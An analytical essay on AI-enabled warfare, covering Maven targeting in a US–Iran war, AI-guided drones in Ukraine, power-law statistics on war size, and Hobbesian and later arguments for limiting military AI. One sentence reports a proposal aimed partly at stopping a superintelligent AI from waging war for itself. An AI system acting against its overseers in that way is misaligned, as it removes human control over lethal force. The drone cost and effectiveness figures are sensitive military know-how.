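# Constraints on war in the age of AI: do states have reasons to limit AI-enabled warfare?

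## What is AI-enabled warfare, and what would make violence planet-scale?

AI-enabled warfare is war in which artificial intelligence helps to find targets, plan operations, make decisions, steer weapons or attack computer networks. At least two current wars are AI-enabled: the United States' campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and the war between Russia and Ukraine. Governments disagree about whether they should agree to limit such warfare, and scholars disagree about whether rival states have any reason to do so. Both questions depend largely on how bad these wars could become, and especially on whether they could grow into planet-scale violence, meaning violence whose reach or consequences no region could escape.

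Several terms in this debate differ mainly in which tasks remain with a person. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or plans while a person formally decides. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the US Defense Department uses essentially this definition. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, fits it. Augmented intelligence combines human judgment with machine analysis, as when a commander chooses among targets that Maven has proposed, though how much judgment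 the commander contributes depends on how long he or she has to review them.

Arms control is any agreed or tacit restraint on developing, making, holding, deploying or using weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an agreed restraint. On most readings, tacit restraint is part of the reason no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The main treaty talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, and a rule limited to those would not cover systems like Maven.

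### The state of war in 2025

Organised violence means killing by states or organised groups. The standard count comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which divides it into three types. State-based conflict has a government on at least one side, as in Ukraine. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups, such as Mexican drug cartels. One-sided violence is the killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. The worst recent case is the massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after a paramilitary force took it in 2025.

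Uppsala University's *UCDP* counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them passed 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year, Uppsala's threshold for a war. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people. Of these, about 76,500 died in one-sided violence and 14,500 in non-state conflict, which leaves roughly 153,000 for state-based conflict. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700.

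Since the end of the Cold War, only 1994, the year of the genocide in Rwanda, and 2022 have been worse. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) gives 310,000 deaths for 2022. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses the same Uppsala data but has published two totals for 2025. The abstract of *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000 killed, while the executive summary gives about 245,000, so Uppsala's own figure is safer to use.

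These counts list a dispute as a state-based conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, so a cyberattack that blacked out a country without killing anyone identifiable would not appear. They also don't separate deaths that AI helped to cause from other deaths. Even the split between soldiers and civilians is unreliable, and Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025), in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*, give shelling and bombing in cities as one example.

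The largest omission is probably indirect deaths from disease, hunger and ruined hospitals. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, which covers 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, reports average mortality of 1,273 per 100,000 people in countries with armed conflict and 962 in those without. The gap of 311 is about 16 times the average rate of battle-related deaths, 19.2 per 100,000. War did not cause the whole gap, since poor countries have more conflict and would have higher mortality even without it. But even a tenth of the gap would exceed the rate of battle-related deaths.

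### Target finding in the war against Iran

Maven merges data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and shortens the path from spotting a target to striking it. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The main facts of its use in Iran are well established. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On the same day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed to several news outlets that American forces were involved.

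Other claims come only from the Pentagon. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. (O'Connor gives the period as one month, which is less exact.) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior official, said at the same conference that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. Both men were promoting the system, and Mazol was also asking Congress for money for military data centres. The user numbers are plausible. The 13,000 figure is harder to interpret because it does not show how many of those targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing.

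That matters most in the case of Minab, where AI's role remains unsettled. Press reports cite outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as causes, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry by late November, so outsiders cannot yet weigh these causes against each other. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the system's output. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The real time per target was longer, because many teams work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared much of the first day's list in advance, but how much longer is not public.

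Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He expects AI that copies existing practice to make the same mistakes faster. He thinks the risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

### Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine

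The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers over a radio link while watching video from its camera. Russian jamming can cut the link before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen, then software locks on to the image and steers the last stretch even if the link fails. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) describes one drone that works this way, the Kolibri 10 Advance.

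Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks the target. In March 2025, CSIS researchers who had interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers reported that humans still made the decisions to attack and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, agreed in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator, for example to identify the target. Both findings are now well over a year old and may be out of date, since the field changes within months.

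According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. An improvement is easy to believe, since a drone that no longer needs its radio link is immune to jamming of that link. But the size of the improvement rests on claims by people who make, buy or use the drones, and the figures do not quite agree. The study also says the rate improves three to four times, which fits only if it started at 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven or eight times.

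There is better evidence of how widely AI-enabled drones are used than of how well they work. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025), the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the journalist David Axe (2026) reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and, in 2026, to the fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Reliable counts for 2026 are lacking. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones make 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but this figure covers every kind of drone, with or without AI.

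### Three routes to planet-scale violence

Neither war involves killing on a planetary scale. The claims below about what could happen later are therefore extrapolated from how armies use AI now, and they are less certain than the record above.

**Greater destructive reach.** AI can let an attacker find and hit more of an enemy's force before it moves or hides, even though it does not make explosives stronger. Against an ordinary army, this means more targets per day, as in Iran. Against a nuclear power, the consequences could be much more serious. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines and trucks so that no first strike can destroy them all. A state whose software became good enough at finding those missiles would have a reason to strike first. It is unclear whether any software will be able to do this, because oceans are large and submarines are quiet. AI could also extend destructive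 reach through weapons that spread by themselves, such as engineered diseases or malicious code.

Some of the reach of modern war has little to do with AI. By late November, Iranian attacks had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, with only a few oil tankers still risking the passage. A regional war can affect countries that are not fighting in it because of where it takes place.

**AI can make attacks cheaper and available to many more actors.** The need for money, software and skill has kept precision attacks in the hands of a few well-funded states, and all three barriers are falling. The evidence from Ukraine is most direct here. The Vyriy 15, a drone with AI terminal guidance, costs around $500 and has reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away, according to *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026). If one or two such drones replace eight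 or nine, the price of a hit falls from over $4,000 to $1,000 or less. CSIS adds that Ukrainian engineers build much of the software from freely available computer-vision tools, and that a soldier can learn to operate the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

There are reasons to doubt that the spread of drones to armed groups would lead to planet-scale violence by itself. A hundred armed groups with good drones would mean more and nastier local wars. For the effects to be global, one of the groups would have to hit something many countries depend on, or draw large states into the fight. Encryption also considerably slows the copying of a drone's software, though an adversary can reproduce the hardware within weeks. And deaths in non-state conflict fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2013. That figure excludes deaths in fighting between rebel groups and governments, so it is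 only a partial test, but the fall is the opposite of what would be expected if cheap drones alone increased violence.

**Decisions too fast to halt.** If two sides both let software find targets and propose responses, each has a reason to shorten human review, because the slower side loses its weapons first. A false alarm could then start a real exchange of fire before anyone with authority understood what was happening. Rushed decisions killed people long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, overwhelmed and within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The two governments had time to contain that incident, but a chain of automated responses might leave less time. Whether AI makes escalation more likely needs to be tested through experiments and war games.

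The Iran war is a partial counterexample. According to the Pentagon, its targeting was the fastest on record, yet the war had not ended nine months later, and leaders had plenty of time to reconsider. By July, the US commander was reportedly telling Washington that few targets were left on the list. Fast targeting is most dangerous in the first hours of a crisis, especially between nuclear-armed states, and much less dangerous over a long campaign.

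### Why the size of past wars gives little comfort

The world has lived with terrible weapons since 1945 without a third world war, but the statistics on the size of wars make that record less reassuring than it seems.

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The larger α is, the rarer large wars are relative to small ones. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in 2018 on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) reports an α of 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars with at least 7,061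 battle deaths.

To get from the exponent to a risk, one adds up the probability of all wars larger than a given size. For a war already above the threshold, this gives

P(at least *x* deaths) = (*x* / 7,061)^−(α − 1) = (*x* / 7,061)^−0.53

Setting *x* at ten times the threshold gives 10^−0.53, or about 0.30. So a war that has passed 7,061 battle deaths has roughly a 30 percent chance of passing 70,610, and uncertainty in α puts the range at about 25 to 35 percent. The chance of each further tenfold increase is also about 30 percent, so a war past the threshold has about a 9 percent chance of reaching a hundred times that size. Its chance of matching the Second World War is about 1.6 percent. Clauset calculates that if human height followed the same pattern, with the average unchanged, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

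A 1.6 percent chance per war adds up over many wars. A new interstate war has begun every 1.91 years on average, and 51 of the 95 recorded wars passed the threshold, which makes about 28 such wars per century. The formula then implies a chance of about 37 percent that at least one of them matches the Second World War. Clauset's own estimate is 43 percent. It comes from a model that draws each future war's size at random from the 95 recorded ones, so it depends heavily on the Second World War, without which the model could not produce a war that large. The power-law estimate depends instead on the exponent, and ranges from about 23 to 55 percent across the exponent's stated error. Both estimates are imprecise, but the error would have to be large for the risk to be negligible.

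All of these figures include only soldiers killed in battle. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a middle estimate of 73 million deaths in the Second World War, including civilians.

Great powers have not fought a war with each other since 1945, and researchers dispute what this "long peace" proves. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined, and he used the long peace as central evidence. Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and found no trend in the last 500 years, the most reliable part of the record. They also calculated that the true average size of a war is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the rare, very large wars that dominate the average mostly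 have not happened yet. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in *Only the Dead* (2019). In remarks published by the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he attributed apparent declines to luck and said that the process of escalation behind both world wars is still in place.

Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But even if nothing about war had changed since 1823, a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars would occur 62 percent of the time. On this model, the calm since 1940 would have to last about another century before it counted as statistical evidence of change.

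That result shows only that the data cannot rule out the possibility that war has not declined, and there is a serious case that it has. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that the list Clauset and Braumoeller used undercounts early wars, which hides a later decline. The list admits 19th-century wars only between states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the American, Russian and Chinese civil wars. Using a different list, of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they find a dramatic fall in the rate of new wars after 1950, which they connect to the lessons the United States and the Soviet Union drew from the Korean War. A review published by PRIO finds Braumoeller rather convincing when he argues that states have not steadily started fewer conflicts since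 1816, but calls his case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused".

The objection to the older data seems right, and a real decline after 1950 is more likely than not, although the new list stops in 2011, before the recent run of conflicts between states. Even so, both sides accept that the distribution of war deaths has a fat tail. Pinker wrote that a war with 100 million dead is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". If wars above the threshold now begin half as often as they did, the 37 percent in the calculation above falls to about 20 percent per century, which is still a very large risk.

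Small wars become very large mostly through escalation. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the killing in each war rose or fell from one year to the next between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Civil wars tended to calm down once they had become very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further, though the data on those cover only 18 wars that lasted more than a year. The researchers expected sharp rises to be rare because each one requires new capacity and political effort. Software that finds a thousand targets in a day and cheap guided drones each reduce part of that requirement. The data cannot show whether this has begun to matter, because they end in 2008, and yearly death counts are too coarse to capture escalation within hours.

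## Why might the future of war depend on new rules for AI?

The case for new rules on AI-enabled warfare extends an old argument about people who live without a government. Philosophers and political scientists worked out most of it before armies used AI, and few of them would accept every step. The steps are:

1. Actors with no common power above them live in insecurity, because each has to guard against the others.
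2. They can bear this only while none of them can destroy the others quickly.
3. Technology removes that protection, as nuclear weapons did for the great powers.
4. AI removes it again, by making attacks faster, cheaper and available to more actors.
5. Security therefore requires shared rules that reach as far as the danger does.

"Shared rules" could mean anything from a world government to an understanding between two presidents, and the argument supports some of these much better than others.

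### Where the steps come from

The claim about insecurity comes from Thomas Hobbes, who considered in *Leviathan* (1651) how individuals would live without a government. He begins chapter 13 by saying that people are roughly equal in their power to kill. The weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. He then names three causes of quarrel: competition for things that two people cannot both have, "diffidence" (meaning distrust) and glory.

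Distrust alone is enough to start a fight. Even someone content to live within modest bounds has neighbours who might not be, and the most reasonable protection is to overpower them first. Hobbes described this condition, now known as the war of all against all. It need not involve much fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

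Hobbes's argument was about individuals, and he did not think that independent rulers armed against one another brought the same misery on their subjects. Anyone who extends his argument to states has to explain when a state becomes as vulnerable as a person.

The main idea of *Bounding Power* (2007), by the American political scientist Daniel Deudney, is violence interdependence, the degree to which actors can violently harm one another. It depends on geography and technology. Two tribes on opposite sides of an ocean have none. Two kingdoms whose armies need months to conquer each other have a good deal, but they can survive without a common government because they have time to arm, find allies or bargain. Individuals in Hobbes's state of nature need a common government to survive because they can kill each other overnight. In Deudney's reading, the area within which people are this vulnerable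 has widened since the Greek city-states. Nuclear missiles, which cross the planet in about half an hour, extended it to the whole world.

Alexander Wendt, another American political scientist, went further in his 2003 article *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He argued that two forces push states towards a common authority. Better weapons make war ever more destructive, and people and states keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, which only a common authority can guarantee. He guessed that the process would take one or two centuries. Countries in his world state could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as they followed a binding common procedure for deciding when anyone could use force.

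The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the claim about technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every dangerous one. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially those involving national security. And human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition.

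He sets a high bar for devastation: the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The Second World War killed about 3 percent. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with apocalyptic motives can bring about the devastation. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
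- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. If nuclear submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might escape almost unharmed, and mutual fear could start the war.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): very many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

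Safe first strike is the type closest to war between states, and Bostrom lists swarms of killer drones and AI among the technologies that might create one. He also includes cases where rivals knowingly accept a small chance of catastrophe. If the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 percent chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A general who lets software approve strikes because the enemy's software is faster accepts risk for a similar reason.

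### The argument applied to AI

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison ask whether AI could let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, and whether it could erode nuclear deterrence. They say that nobody can answer with confidence, but that the risk is serious enough for governments to act. They argue from the Cold War that enemies racing to build a terrible weapon can still find common interests. For example, neither superpower wanted the bomb to spread or a war to start by mistake.

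Under their proposals, the United States would set up a national commission to recommend mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power that large models need and tests for extreme risks before release. The American and Chinese presidents would meet privately to discuss the dangers, and an advisory group of scientists from both countries would prepare further talks. Later, countries with advanced AI would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

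Kissinger and Allison reject a pause in AI development, a ban on AI and control by a global governmental body, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. This is in slight tension with their own call for an international agency. But an agency can oversee without taking control, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects facilities that governments still own and run.

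The second essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), was published a year after Kissinger's death. It is gloomier about the rivalry than the first and vaguer about remedies. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Craig Mundie was a senior executive at Microsoft.) It warns of an "existential security dilemma". In a security dilemma, one state's defensive arming makes others less safe and leads them to arm. In the essay's version, the first government to possess an AI more intelligent than any human would want to stop anyone else from getting one, and would assume that its rivals were thinking the same. This applies Hobbes's reasoning about striking first to states.

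Secrecy makes the problem worse. States may train models on closed networks, stop publishing research or publish misleading results, so that no government knows whether it is ahead. Leaders who assume the worst would then put speed and secrecy before safety. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie depart from Hobbes on one point. He thought equality led to conflict, whereas they think the international order has held partly because states were roughly equal, and they fear the gap AI could open between them. Both views could be right, since rough equality gives each side reason both to be afraid and to hesitate.

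The essay says little about what governments should do. Its main hope is that AI might itself find settlements that human negotiators miss. A year later, Schmidt (2025) pointed out in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* that the nuclear powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that nothing similar exists for AI models. Such an agreement would be hard to create, since anyone can download and run a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kissinger and Allison had counted on a narrow window in which only the United States and China could build the most advanced systems. Published models make a deal between those two governments less effective at stopping the technology from spreading.

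### Does AI remove the protection?

For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union could quickly destroy each other, yet both survived without a common government. The claim that actors cannot bear insecurity under these conditions is therefore false as it stands. Both states survived partly because neither could destroy the other and escape retaliation. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

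A better version would be that actors can tolerate insecurity only while none of them can destroy another without facing retaliation. Even this may overstate how well deterrence works, because scholars disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

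With that correction, each of the three routes to planet-scale violence bypasses deterrence. One makes a first strike safer, another gives the means of mass destruction to people who do not fear retaliation, and the third leads a state to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in a book chapter whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. Their threshold for catastrophe was much lower than Bostrom's: one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it soon, because production limits and costs made them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They found a significantly higher potential for catastrophe from combining AI with nuclear weapons, and described six ways in which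 AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

The analysis came before Ukraine built nearly two million drones in a single year, so its point about production limits looks weaker now. Its conclusion about swarms probably still holds, since most of those drones have short ranges and an attacker would have to get huge numbers of them close to cities in several parts of the world. On present evidence, the case that AI could lead to planet-scale violence is strongest for nuclear forces and weakest for cheap drones. Engineered diseases fall somewhere in between, with greater uncertainty.

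### Four kinds of rule

The argument could support at least four kinds of rule. Kissinger and Allison's history of the nuclear age contains an example of each, though states never put the first into practice.

| Kind of rule | Nuclear example | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| World authority | A UN body as the sole owner of atomic weapons, which the United States proposed in 1946 | No weaker rule would be enough, states would give up control of their weapons, and the authority would not become a worse danger |
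| Treaty among great powers | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | The main rivals each gain from it and can check that the others comply |
| Mutual restraint without a treaty | The superpowers' informal agreement not to interfere with surveillance of their territory | Each side can see whether the other is holding back, and can respond if it stops |
| Limits on particular uses | The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The parties can define the use clearly and lose little by giving it up |

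The last kind overlaps with the others because states can limit a particular use by treaty or by custom. The historian Niall Ferguson has in mind something close to mutual restraint without a treaty when he urges détente between Washington and Beijing.

According to the first four steps of the argument, the present situation is dangerous. That is a reason to adopt any rule that reduces the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. A limit on a single use of AI is worth adopting even if it removes only a small part of the danger. One example, from a 2017 study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, is a ban on letting AI control a "dead man's switch" for nuclear weapons, a device that launches them if their commanders stop responding. A world authority is much harder to justify, because its drawbacks are so serious that it makes sense only if nothing less drastic would work.

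Whether a measure short of a world authority would work depends on the type of vulnerability. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among a handful of governments could remove much of the danger of a first strike. Bostrom observes that a change of attitude in even a few powerful states would help a great deal, and that a safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, an agreement among great powers would not be enough, because a single state that failed to police its laboratories would endanger everyone. The case for a world authority therefore rests mainly on weapons that small groups could use, and AI's contribution to those is harder to establish.

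Hobbes's text also supports the weaker rules more than his reputation suggests. In chapter 14 he says that people should give up their right to do anything they like when others are willing to do the same, and that nobody has a reason to do so alone. He adds that promises bind only because people fear the consequences of breaking them. He thought that among individuals this fear required a sovereign, but among great powers it can come from the rival, who will resume building the weapon if the other side cheats. That works only if cheating is discovered in time, which is a serious problem for AI. Kissinger and Allison concede that the deployment of AI is difficult to observe, whereas inspectors could count nuclear weapons.

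*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes that all states formally end existing wars and renounce new ones, partly to prevent a superintelligent AI from waging war for a government or for itself. Draper admits that the strategy cannot cope with non-state actors. The United Nations Charter already forbids force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, yet eight conflicts between states were under way in 2025. Another general promise would probably add little unless the states that made it had a way to enforce it.

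### A shared need does not create an institution

Even if security requires shared rules, states may fail to create them. Bostrom offers the Cold War as evidence. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, and eliminating most of their weapons would have reduced the risk and saved trillions of dollars. Instead, their arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

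The idea of a world authority failed even though it had practical-minded supporters. Allison (2024) stresses that Henry Stimson, the American war secretary during the Second World War and a famously tough statesman, was among those who wanted some form of international control over the bomb. The resulting Baruch Plan failed in 1946, while the destruction of Hiroshima was still a recent memory.

Wendt answers that the struggle for recognition provides the motive that a shared need does not. But that struggle has often broken up larger political units. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies wanted recognition as states of their own. Wendt could reply, perhaps rightly, that peoples must gain recognition as states before they will accept a common authority. Even so, his timetable of a century or two is of little use if Kissinger and Allison are correct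 that states must agree on restraints before they build AI into their defences.

Deudney's position is easier to defend because it claims less. He says which arrangements would make people secure under given conditions, but people may fail to build them and remain insecure. Bostrom treats the objection as a reason to start early. Agreements take years to negotiate, one reluctant state can delay them, and there could be very little time between a danger becoming obvious and protection being needed. He therefore wants states to use periods of relative peace to build better ways of settling disputes. This is good advice, but it gives no reason to expect that states will follow it.

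Fear might give states the motive they lack to agree on rules for military AI. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that rules often follow once people perceive an extreme risk, citing nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention. They also report that American and Chinese officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026. But in their account neither government is prepared to slow down, because each worries that restraint would help the other. Fear of a rival therefore weakens the support for rules that fear of a common disaster creates. A rule has a better chance if it does little to reduce military strength, which again favours limits on particular uses.

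### A world authority could itself be a danger

Hobbes's remedy for insecurity was a sovereign whom no subject could resist. A world sovereign of this kind would leave nobody outside its reach to oppose it or take in refugees. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. The surveillance he thinks some vulnerabilities would require adds to the danger. In one scenario everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they come in, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

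Deudney replies that there is an alternative to having either no government or an all-powerful one. He thinks too much concentrated power threatens security as much as anarchy does, so he favours what he calls negarchy, in which members bind one another and no one rules them all. His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War, when the states shared a government with limited powers and a small army while keeping their own militias. The example shows that such a union is possible, but it is a mixed precedent for the world. The union ended in a very bloody war, and for much of its life its members had foreign powers to fear, which a union of all humanity would not. Deudney also leaves unclear how today's states could form such a union without the violence and hierarchy he wants to avoid.

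Bostrom replies more cautiously that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for a world authority, in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not say that the authority's benefits outweigh its dangers. The authority would need only the power to prevent catastrophes such as great-power wars and arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and could leave other matters to states. This limit reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a body able to stop any great power from going to war would be strong enough to do much else. If permanent tyranny would be about as bad as devastation, a world authority is worth having only if it lowers the risk of devastation by more than it raises the risk of tyranny, and nobody has good estimates of either change.

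Bostrom also allows that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower could be enough if it became dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. This is the weakest part of his reply, because rival states might well fight to stop any country from becoming that dominant. A limit on one use of AI does not create a dominant power for states to fight over, and the states that agreed to it can drop it if it turns out to be a mistake.

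## Why might leaders accept a world without limits?

Even a modest limit on military AI requires leaders who prefer it to no limit, and many may not. They may find armed rivalry bearable, fear that a rival would gain more from a deal, be personally shielded from the harms of war, or expect to win. A leader who refuses limits may be serving the country well if rivalry is in fact bearable or a deal would favour the rival. That is much harder to argue if the leader refuses because other people would be the ones to die, or because of overconfidence about winning.

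### Rulers in a posture of war

Hobbes compares sovereigns to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, because they keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. He calls this a posture of war, yet he thinks it spares ordinary people the misery of life without government, because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", who can farm and trade behind the forts.

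Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, gives two further reasons why states can bear the lack of a common ruler better than individuals can. The first is that states are harder to destroy. He cites Spinoza's remark that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a state can arrange a defence that depends on no single member. He also cites Clausewitz, who held that war is a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and that a defeated state may recover. The second is that states do not share the equal vulnerability that made life unbearable for Hobbes's individuals. A great power or an island has less to fear than a small country beside a strong one.

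Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed to rule the whole world, so Hobbes could easily have imagined a world sovereign, but he never proposed one. In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), Grewal argues that Hobbes saw good government at home as the remedy for foreign war because he expected a well-ordered state to be less aggressive abroad.

All of this assumes that the sovereign can protect its people, and Hobbes says later in *Leviathan* that they owe it obedience only as long as it can. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) cites the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who concluded that a state that dragged its population into a war of extermination would lose its claim to their obedience. Nuclear missiles can destroy a country's industry and most of its people without first defeating its army.

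Bull considers whether nuclear weapons leave states as vulnerable as individuals, and answers that the weapons have not so far pushed states towards a common government. In his view, fear of death has instead kept the nuclear powers armed and watching each other, and many people have come to see their own vulnerability as a guarantee of peace. Grewal notes that Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the period, drew the opposite conclusion and came to support a world state.

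Bull is right about what leaders did. But their willingness to live with the danger tells us little about how large it is.

For non-nuclear war, Hobbes's argument holds up better than one might expect. Missiles and drones have hit Ukraine's power stations for years, yet its government still collects taxes, runs trains and oversees the production of millions of drones. Leaders elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a society can survive a long AI-enabled war. The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz is evidence against his argument, because it threatens industry in countries that nobody has attacked.

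Even where the argument works, it does not support a world without limits. Hobbes accepted that sovereigns have no common ruler, but he still thought they had reason to follow certain rules. Bull lists several of these "articles of peace": keep agreements, give up some freedom of action if others do the same, protect envoys and accept arbitration. Sovereigns must follow them only when it is safe to do so, which it often is not. A leader who agreed with Hobbes on all this would reject a world government but could still sign a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

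### Who would gain more from a deal?

The realist school of international relations holds that a limit could fail even if it left every state better off. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states that feel insecure care less about whether both sides will gain than about who will gain more. If a limit on military AI saved one rival $20 billion a year and the other $10 billion, both would be richer. But the first could spend its extra $10 billion on missiles, and the second might then be less safe than it was without the deal.

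Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this concern from five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states.
- Every state has some ability to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- States want above all to survive.
- They think strategically about how to do so, though they sometimes miscalculate.

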